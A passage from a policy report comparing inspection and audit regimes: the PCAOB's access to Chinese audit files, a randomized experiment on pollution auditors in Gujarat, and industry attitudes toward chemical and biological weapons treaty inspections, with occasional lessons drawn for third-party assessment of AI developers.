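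The PCAOB found such deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected across all firms in 2022. If the two Chinese firms had the same rate and each audit were independent, the chance of finding seven or more deficient audits out of eight would be less than 1%. Their audits were therefore probably worse than average, although eight audits inspectors chose for their sensitivity cannot give a reliable rate for China. The PCAOB had said in December that the number and type of faults resembled those in other countries it inspected for the first time. This suggests that audit firms improve once they expect inspections, or that inspectors find the easiest faults first.

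Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

### The companies that left

Some companies gave up their American listings before the inspections began. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the NYSE. They were China Life Insurance, PetroChina, Sinopec, the aluminium producer Chalco and a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai. The airlines China Eastern and China Southern followed in January 2023. The companies' stated reasons included the cost of maintaining a listing and low trading volumes in New York.

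These reasons may be genuine, but the departures also meant that opening the remaining files would do China less harm. For example, a retailer might value its American listing at 50 units, while opening its audit files would do China 5 units of harm by exposing secrets. A state oil company might value its listing at only 5, while opening its files would do 40 units of harm.

| Chinese policy under threat of a ban | Listings lost | Secrets exposed | Total cost |
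|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse inspection | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Keep both companies listed and open all files | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Withdraw the oil company and open the retailer's files | 5 | 5 | 10 |

China loses nothing by refusing inspections if there is no ban, so it keeps every file closed. Under a ban, its best policy is to withdraw the oil company and open the other companies' files. Withdrawal shielded a company's later audits from inspection but not its past ones, since the PCAOB drew its sample from a group that included state-owned companies.

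Exclusion from a market thus works best on companies that need the market and have little to hide. An AI developer could respond to an audit law in the same way, by keeping its most sensitive model out of the market that requires audits and using it only internally. A law that also covered internal use would prevent this, provided the developer still operated within the country's jurisdiction.

### Whether the threat produced the access

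In a statement published by the PCAOB (2022), Williams said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She was praising the legislators who had given her agency that power, so her statement alone does not establish that the leverage was the cause.

The timing supports her argument, since more than a decade of talks failed while refusal had no consequences, and China conceded within nine months of the first formal finding against it. The PCAOB began requesting documents for three investigations in March 2022, and the CSRC started helping it obtain them in April, before any agreement existed. That month, the CSRC also proposed dropping a rule that Chinese regulators should lead on-site inspections by foreign authorities.

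China also had its own reasons to cooperate. The Luckin fraud had damaged trust in other Chinese companies, and the government wanted private firms to be able to raise money abroad while the economy was slowing. In March 2022, as Chinese technology shares were falling steeply, Vice-Premier Liu He promised support for overseas listings and said that the audit talks had made progress. But the shares were falling partly because the SEC had that month named the first five companies at risk of a ban. The threat of a ban mattered because China needed foreign capital, so China's own reasons for cooperating are hard to separate from the US pressure.

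The form of the 2022 agreement made it easier for China to accept, but it doesn't explain why China accepted it that year. A trading ban is clearly not always necessary, since most of the other jurisdictions where the PCAOB works admitted its inspectors before the HFCAA existed, and the negotiators might have reached a deal anyway once they found an acceptable form for it. But Chinese officials had rejected inspections for years, and the roles they kept in 2022 were small enough that they could probably have had them earlier.

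This is a single case, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the Act. Most likely, the threat was necessary for access in 2022, and the departures and the managed access made it easier for China to yield. It is much less clear that a smaller penalty would have worked. The four audit firms' settlements of $500,000 each had not changed Chinese policy, whereas the ban put the listings of companies as large as Alibaba at risk.

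### Access and oversight since 2025

The agreement was still in use in October 2026, when the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China for the first time. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing, and that Washington was scrutinising the agreement more closely. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American position was that inspections in China would meet the usual standard and that cooperation depended on continued complete access.

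The threat behind the agreement may be weakening because fewer Chinese companies are coming to New York. 聯合新聞網's *陸企赴美上市 降到冰點* (2026) reports that only three had listed there in 2026 by September, the fewest in two decades. It attributes the decline to tighter Chinese approvals and stricter American listing rules, including a requirement that Chinese companies raise at least $25 million when they list on Nasdaq. Alibaba and others have also built up listings in Hong Kong, where they could continue to trade after an American ban. In the example above, this corresponds to the value of the retailer's listing falling from 50 towards 5, the point at which China would be indifferent between opening the file and losing the listing.

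The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the Senate's procedural rules blocked the provision. Williams left in July after the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* notes that enforcement actions fell that year.

The SEC (2026) then approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for 2026, a cut of 9.4%, and reduced the chairman's pay by 52%. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an audit firm cannot punish the PCAOB by withholding payment, as governments can punish WADA. But the SEC approves the budget every year and appoints the board, and Atkins described the fee as working like a tax on business. A government that wants the PCAOB to do less can therefore still limit its work.

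Logothetis has also changed how the PCAOB works. He wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments to find risky clients, which he said in April could let the PCAOB inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In June the board proposed dropping the requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes a plan to focus more on firms' quality-control systems and less on individual files.

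This approach could send scarce inspectors where faults are most likely, but it requires more trust in a firm's assessment of itself, which would be least reliable where the firm's controls are weakest. When the PCAOB read the files of eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, it found deficiencies in seven, although both firms belonged to global networks with their own quality controls.

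## Pollution audits in Gujarat

The PCAOB checks samples of auditors' work, but listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested what happens when the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same factories.

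### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), which regulates about 20,000 factories.

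The rules included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and the GPCB could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen had urged Congress to make American companies rotate their auditors too, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require it.

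The prices suggest that these safeguards did not work. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The average payment that factories reported was 24,000 rupees, whereas a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

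The GPCB considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the GPCB did not follow up on them, but lost.

### Readings just below the limit

The researchers hired engineering colleges to find out how much the factories really polluted. Soon after the auditors' visits, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning the factories. One of these pollutants was suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in chimney gas. Its legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

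At factories that chose their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings clustered where the colleges' readings did not, which suggests that auditors were lying. If factories had spent just enough on pollution control to pass, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most factories could barely meet, both sets of readings would have clustered in the same place. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to flatter a client would have no reason to leave these out, so some auditors had probably just written down a safe number without measuring anything.

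### Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditor

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 in the old one. The GPCB informed the first group of the new rules by letter, and these factories had no say in the change.

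The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the reformed system, and the factory had to use that auditor. Whatever the findings, the auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit. The engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.

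In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They ranked the auditors by the average difference between their readings and the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
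| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Far more of the auditors' particulate readings than the colleges' fell just below the limit, which shows that some auditors were still misreporting.

The reform appears to have changed how existing auditors reported, not just attracted more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, which suggests that auditors who had helped factories hide pollution knew how to measure it.

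### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could measure the effect of the whole package but not of any one part. With only 473 factories, they could not have obtained meaningful results by testing each part in a separate group.

The researchers have weaker evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution in the reformed system fell gradually through the first year, then rose sharply when the bonuses began. Cleaner factories could explain the fall, but factories had no new reason to pollute more at the start of the second year, so the bonuses probably made auditors more truthful. However, this is a comparison over time, and the researchers also reassigned auditors that year. There is also tentative evidence that the checks improved accuracy. In the last season, the colleges also re-measured pollution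 at some factories in the old system, and auditors who had recently been checked there reported more accurately.

The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If checks are the only change, factories can still look for lenient auditors, and auditors still gain from being known as lenient. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for laboratory tests. METR's refusal of payment likewise solves only part of the problem, because AI companies still choose whether to invite it.

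### Why the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A standard deviation describes how widely readings spread around their average. Using it as the unit lets researchers combine pollutants measured on different scales.

For example, the standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen wastewater will use up in a river, was 203 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations is therefore about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But the average reading was 191, so a factory that started at the average and made this cut would still be at about five times the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase small enough to be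 due to chance.

The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They preferred the uncapped estimate because those factories had broken the rules before, and other samples from the same sites were also far above average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

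The reform made the GPCB more likely to learn about violations it already punished, without changing the factories' legal limits or penalties. In the year before the experiment, the GPCB had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories. It kept this penalty mainly for the worst polluters. Closure warnings and disconnections made up fewer than 10% of its actions when its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

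This is the deterrence condition from the start of the report, with a higher probability of detection *p* and the same penalty *P*. Suppose cleaning up costs a factory 10 and disconnection costs it 50. A friendly auditor reveals the pollution 5% of the time, and an honest one 80%.

| | Chance of disconnection once the GPCB knows | Expected penalty, friendly auditor | Expected penalty, honest auditor |
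|---|---|---|---|
| Factory slightly over the limit | 10% | 0.25 | 4 |
| Factory far over the limit | 70% | 1.75 | 28 |

Only a very dirty factory with an honest auditor saves money by cleaning up. The results fit this pattern, as the dirtiest readings fell sharply while the cleaner three-quarters barely changed. Cleaning up may also have been fairly cheap, because the researchers heard that many factories had installed pollution controls under pressure from the GPCB and left them switched off.

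Honest auditors would probably have achieved much less if the GPCB had been unable to shut factories down. Yet in each of the two years, about 30% of the factories in the reformed system submitted no audit, a share similar to that in the old system, even though the law allowed the GPCB to close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but many factories that submitted nothing went unpunished. In the old system, the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely to submit nothing, as one would expect where refusing an audit has milder consequences than failing it.

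### Twice as many inspections

The same four researchers also tested whether the GPCB could reduce pollution by sending its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes a sample of 960 factories, of which 481 received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The GPCB could not choose which factories received the extra inspections.

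Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that inspections doubled but compliance rose only slightly. In their earlier report to the funder, they had suggested that an inspection was too many steps away from a penalty to deter anyone. By 2018 they gave more weight to poor targeting. The GPCB punished extreme violators severely, but random inspections found fewer of them than inspections of factories the GPCB chose itself.

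When the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to pollute the most ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that the inspections the GPCB chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

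Random selection was useful in the audit experiment because it stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors, but wasteful in the inspection experiment because it stopped officials from going where they expected the worst pollution. The inspection result gives some support to the PCAOB's plan to direct its inspectors towards risky clients, but a regulator can target only what it knows about. Duflo and colleagues found that the GPCB's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

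### From experiment to policy

The GPCB itself sought out researchers in 2009 to help reform the audit system, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, reports that in 2012 the GPCB's leadership approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The changes took effect in January 2015.

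India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and supplement regulators' monitoring. A designated agency certifies and supervises the auditors, who can lose their registration for misconduct. But *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

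These decisions show that officials consider random assignment practical, but they don't show that it keeps working beyond the experiment's two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, using estimates of pollution's harm that may not apply to Gujarat.

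### What would be harder with AI

The rechecks worked because the auditors and the colleges were measuring the same thing. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar results, and the law sets the limit for those results. There is no settled standard for judging an AI model's safety case, so two competent teams can read the same one and disagree in good faith about whether it is adequate. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward an assessor for guessing that team's opinion.

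Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms audited factories in the sample, and more firms volunteered for the reformed system than it needed. Only a handful of organisations are qualified to assess frontier models, and several already work for more than one developer. If a regulator drew one of four assessors at random, a developer could still try to stay on good terms with all four. The same small group would also have to do the rechecks, and its members may hesitate to criticise an organisation that will later check them.

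Assigning a new assessor every year would waste much of what the last one had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. They add that auditors can have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them in a market, but that this incentive is not enough without oversight, as the collapse of Arthur Andersen illustrates.

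Rechecks are more promising for narrower questions about AI. A second team can repeat a sample of the tests that measure how often a model gives dangerous instructions, or compare a company's declared training runs with its computing records. When a question requires judgement, the second team can at least check whether the first read the documents and ran the tests it claimed to, as PCAOB inspectors do when they read an auditor's working papers.

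## Chemical plants that accepted inspection and drug companies that opposed it

Unlike Gujarat's factories, which had no say in the rules for their audits, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Europe helped write the rules under which international inspectors enter their plants. The rules are part of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors check that commercial plants are not making them.

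The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. Its members spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have sent inspectors to drug and biotechnology companies. The companies' American trade association objected to much of it, and the US government rejected the draft in 2001.

Both treaties concerned companies whose ordinary equipment could also make weapons and whose profits depended on trade secrets. Both would have required the companies to declare their activities and admit foreign inspectors.

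### Why chemical companies wanted a treaty

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War, and the industry then lobbied successfully against American ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, traces the industry's later support for arms control to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons.

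By then the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would have looked terrible. The CMA also thought it would do better to help shape the treaty than to be presented with a finished one.

In September 1989, diplomats met companies representing about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity in Canberra, Australia. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work for a ban on chemical weapons, and then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes these meetings as highly useful.

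In June 1991 the associations asked the negotiators to extend inspections to any plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients, with plants chosen at random. The draft concentrated on plants that made listed chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and most of these plants were in Western countries. The change would have made cheating harder, subjected foreign competitors to the same burden, and reduced the chance of a visit to any one plant. Like the clean athlete in the doping dilemma, the companies had more reason to accept inspection if their rivals faced it too.

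The negotiators widened the inspections, though less than the industry had suggested. The US government liked the proposal at first but became worried about sensitive military sites that made or stored listed chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage to protect their young chemical industries.

### Rehearsing the inspections

Governments tested inspections at working plants before they finished the treaty. One trial is described in the papers of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the CWC. Government experts played the part of an international authority and tested whether inspectors could be reasonably certain that a plant served only permitted purposes without exposing the company's secrets. Germany and Britain held two joint practice inspections, and New Zealand, Australia and Spain ran trials of their own. FAS's *Industry, business support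 CWC*, a White House fact sheet from 1997, credits the CMA with seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities.

In the third American trial inspection, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, Monsanto placed one of its own chemical engineers, who did not know the plant, on the inspection team and told him to gather as much proprietary information as he could. After two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading records, he had learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

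The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a possible worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. Still, the exercise showed that the industry's fear was reasonable and that companies would need to restrict what inspectors could see. At the second American trial, the host company had tried one such restriction by keeping sensitive documents in a locked container at the plant, so that inspectors could consult them again on later visits without taking copies home.

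The study concluded that inspections might increase industrial espionage only slightly. To steal a particular secret, a spy would have to join the inspectorate, get onto the right team and know where in the plant to look, whereas bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier.

### Managed access inside a plant

The OPCW inspects plants more strictly the closer their chemicals are to a weapon. The treaty sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The thresholds and times below come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

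| Chemicals | Example | Yearly amount that makes a plant open to inspection | Notice | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their last-stage ingredients | Sarin | 10 kg | 24 hours | Set in an agreement with the plant |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, found in ballpoint ink | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with wide commercial use | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
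| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A company starts protecting its secrets before inspectors arrive. It identifies the equipment from which a trained engineer could learn something valuable, plans a route that avoids unrelated areas and trains managers as escorts. It can cover a reactor with a shroud, put tape over a gauge, turn off computers and lock away papers. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that companies might waste money by protecting too much, since tape often works as well as an expensive shroud.

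The inspectors then check whether the company's declaration is true. Suppose a plant bought 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, and its sales of ink and other products account for 480. The inspectors will ask about the missing 20 tonnes. They need figures for purchases, production and shipments to make this calculation, but not reaction temperatures or customers' names, so the company can withhold those.

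Chemical samples could reveal more than records do, because residue on a valve may contain traces of other products made with the same equipment. The company can therefore ask inspectors to analyse samples at the plant and look only for chemicals covered by the treaty. The inspectors then learn only whether such a chemical is present.

Routine visits cover declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives. That country must then allow as much access as it can, though it may protect national security and must respect its own constitution. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, also permits random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number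 of buildings. If one of 40 buildings hides a weapons laboratory and the inspectors pick 10, they have a 25% chance of entering it.

Managed access differs from refusal because a country that shrouds an object or closes a building must still make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the object or building is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of the shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. By comparison, the published secrecy terms at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly let an evaluator tell readers that something has been left out.

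Nobody knows how well the duty would work in a serious dispute, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The OPCW has much more experience with routine visits, where the plant usually has little to lose by answering inspectors.

Secrets also need protection after the inspectors leave a plant. OPCW staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends. Each member can reject inspectors it does not trust, but a rejection takes effect only after 30 days, too late to stop a visit already under way. The OPCW's director-general can lift the immunity of an inspector who leaks, but that matters only if a government has the person in custody and is willing to prosecute.

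Greco judged that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under similar rules, had kept companies' secrets well, and that complaints about its staff were few and minor. But he warned that too much confidentiality could hide the information that gives outsiders confidence in a treaty.

### Trade restrictions and the vote in the Senate

Companies in countries that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) would lose business. Members may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. They had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after the treaty took effect, and Schedule 3 exports to non-members require a certificate that the buyer will not make weapons.

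The CMA estimated that these rules put $500 million to $600 million of American two-way chemical trade at risk each year. Fred Webber, its president, warned senators about lost overseas sales in a letter that FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes, and put the industry's exports at $60 billion. Even if all the trade at risk had been exports, it would have been at most 1% of that total. The loss would have been small for the industry but could have been serious for a company that depended on a listed chemical.

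The United States could not avoid the penalty by delaying. By the autumn of 1996, enough other countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect, by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

At a hearing that month, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Jesse Helms argued that the CMA spoke for 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who thought large companies' skill with bureaucracies served as "a sort of barrier to entry" against smaller ones. If so, large companies could have supported inspections to raise their rivals' costs.

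The treaty's thresholds make this less likely. Senator Joe Biden told the committee that 11 American facilities would fall under the Schedule 1 rules, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. As many as 1,800 companies making other organic chemicals would have to report, mostly on a short form. The plants most likely to be inspected therefore belonged largely to the big manufacturers that were asking for the treaty. Biden also pointed out that the United States had insisted on the trade penalties its companies now feared.

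The United States still limited its consent to inspections. The 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The companies had wanted samples analyzed on site. The president's veto weakens the challenge inspection, and other governments could claim the same right.

### The draft protocol for biology

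By 2001, Tibor Toth, the Hungarian diplomat chairing the BWC talks, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, governments would declare certain sites that could make either medicines or weapons, inspectors would visit a random selection of them, and a member that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. Supporters wanted any government considering a weapons programme to be unsure that it could keep the programme hidden, though they did not expect visits to catch many violators in the act.

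The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies, feared that inspectors would learn confidential information and that a mistaken accusation would ruin a company's reputation. It also expected expensive new regulations. It wanted inspected companies to have due process and a presumption of innocence.

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft even with changes. In his speech, published as the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he repeated the industry's worries but put more weight on whether inspections could work. A chemical weapons programme needs recognisable plants, so a country can list them all, and a plant missing from the list is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley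 estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites.

If a country has 10,000 such sites and declares 1,000 of them, and inspectors visit 50 of those each year, the average site has a 1 in 200 chance of a visit that year. A government planning a violation would choose an undeclared site. Mahley added that most visits would be in the countries with the most biotechnology, which he thought were among the least likely to cheat.

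Inspectors can account for thiodiglycol by tallying quantities, but this method does not work for microbes. A vial of bacteria can grow into a large batch within days, so inspectors can infer little from a missing quantity. Vaccine makers also have legitimate reasons to keep dangerous organisms, so finding one proves much less than finding sarin.

This weakness makes false suspicion more likely. In the following example with invented numbers, inspectors visit 1,000 sites, of which one makes weapons.

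| | Clear evidence | Ambiguous evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weapons site looks suspicious | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that an innocent site looks suspicious | 0.1% | 2% |
| Innocent sites under suspicion, on average | 1 | 20 |
| Share of suspicions that are correct | 47% | 1.5% |

When the evidence is ambiguous, nearly every company under suspicion is innocent, and the inspectors probably miss the weapons site. Mahley noted that managed access could make the problem worse, since a company that often used its right to cover equipment might seem to be hiding a weapon. It might then have to reveal the secret it had been protecting to clear its name.

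### What the practice visits showed

Supporters of the protocol had evidence from practice inspections. British officials held them at pharmaceutical sites in the early 1990s, Britain and Brazil held a joint practice visit in 1996, and Australia tested an inspection of a biological production plant the same year. These governments generally reported that inspectors could do their work under managed access without learning commercial secrets.

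These trials are good evidence against the claim that any visit must expose a company's secrets. They are weaker evidence of what would happen under a treaty, because the hosts had volunteered and the governments that reported the results mostly wanted a protocol. A stricter test would have included someone with the same instructions as the Monsanto engineer. The trials also could not resolve Mahley's main objection, because a visit to an honest company does not show whether inspectors would recognise a dishonest one.

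American drug companies had not tested the rules as thoroughly as the CMA had. In 2004, three years after the rejection, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published plans for trial inspections drawn up by more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers. CSIS thought their industry could be as useful as the chemical industry had been. These experts' willingness to design inspections suggests that the industry was not united in opposing them.

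### What explains the difference

Drug companies had more valuable secrets to protect. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a new pesticide took an average of 10 years and $25 million to develop and test, whereas a new drug took 12 years and about $194 million. Drug companies' secrets may also have been easier to steal. A swab with living cells from a production tank might let a competitor grow the same strain, whereas a visitor who memorised the layout of a chemical plant would still have to build one. The weights of an AI model are similarly portable, because a competitor with a copy could run the model without having to train it.

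Yet some of these companies already admitted foreign inspectors. American makers of certain sterile drugs could sell them in Britain only if British officials periodically inspected their American plants, and the companies paid for the visits. These inspections were less strict than those under the protocol, because the British agency gave a month or two of notice and needed a company's permission to release information. But they show that drug companies would accept inspection to gain access to a market.

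PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization also supported the CWC in 1997. The treaty placed little burden on many of their members because it exempted plants that made ordinary organic chemicals through biological processes. Even so, their opposition to the protocol is hard to attribute simply to a dislike of inspectors. The value of their secrets probably explains how hard drug companies bargained better than why they opposed the result.

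The difficulty of detection is an explanation with stronger support. It was central to the American government's case, and it reflects a real difference between chemistry and biology. It also gave companies a reason to resist, because inspections would have exposed them to leaks and false accusations while providing little protection against weapons. The United States complained both that inspectors would find too little and that their visits would reveal too much. Both can be true, because a tour may show how a company arranges its production without showing what it intends to produce, though critics found the combination odd.

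The consequences of staying outside a treaty also differed sharply. Companies facing the CWC in 1997 could accept inspection or lose trade, since the treaty was about to take effect anyway. The BWC talks worked by consensus, so the United States could block the protocol, and its companies then had no treaty to be left out of. China made a similar calculation and kept its audit files closed while refusal had almost no consequences. The trade penalty helps explain the chemical industry's urgency in 1997, but it does not explain why the CMA began supporting a ban in 1978, long before anyone had agreed on the penalty.

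Chemical companies clearly improved the treaty's rules by helping to draft them. The provisions for on-site analysis and many of the confidentiality rules came from industry. Companies that have rehearsed an inspection also have less to fear from one. It is less clear that taking part in the drafting led the industry to accept inspection. The CMA had already decided to support a ban when it joined the talks, and it joined partly because it expected a treaty with or without its help. Drug companies had less reason to spend years improving a protocol that they thought their government might block.

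Detection and the consequences of refusal therefore best explain the different outcomes, and participation helped turn the chemical industry's general support into rules it could accept. Drug companies also had less reputation to gain from supporting a treaty, because they had no equivalent of Agent Orange to overcome. With only two treaties to compare, it is uncertain how much each cause mattered.

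### Who ended the biological talks

Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, attribute the collapse of the talks to the American rejection of the protocol. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that about fifty countries, nearly all the participants, had spoken in favour of concluding the negotiations. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

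Others think the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments wanted concessions that would have weakened the convention. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to end export controls among members and delete protections for companies' secrets. The Acronym Institute relayed a suspicion that some delegations had endorsed the draft to gain political credit, knowing that the United States was about to reject it. Fewer governments may therefore have been willing to accept inspections than endorsed the draft.

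Historians also disagree about how much the drug companies influenced the decision. The companies' objections appear throughout Mahley's speech, but so does the protection of America's biodefence programme, which he described as the largest of any country in the talks. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had involved building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government might therefore have rejected the protocol to protect its own secrets, even if every drug company had supported it.

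In December 2022 BWC members set up a working group whose agenda includes compliance and verification, but the group failed to agree on a set of measures at its December 2024 meeting. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of 2026 the BWC still has no inspectors. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

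## Self-regulation in nuclear power and the chemical industry

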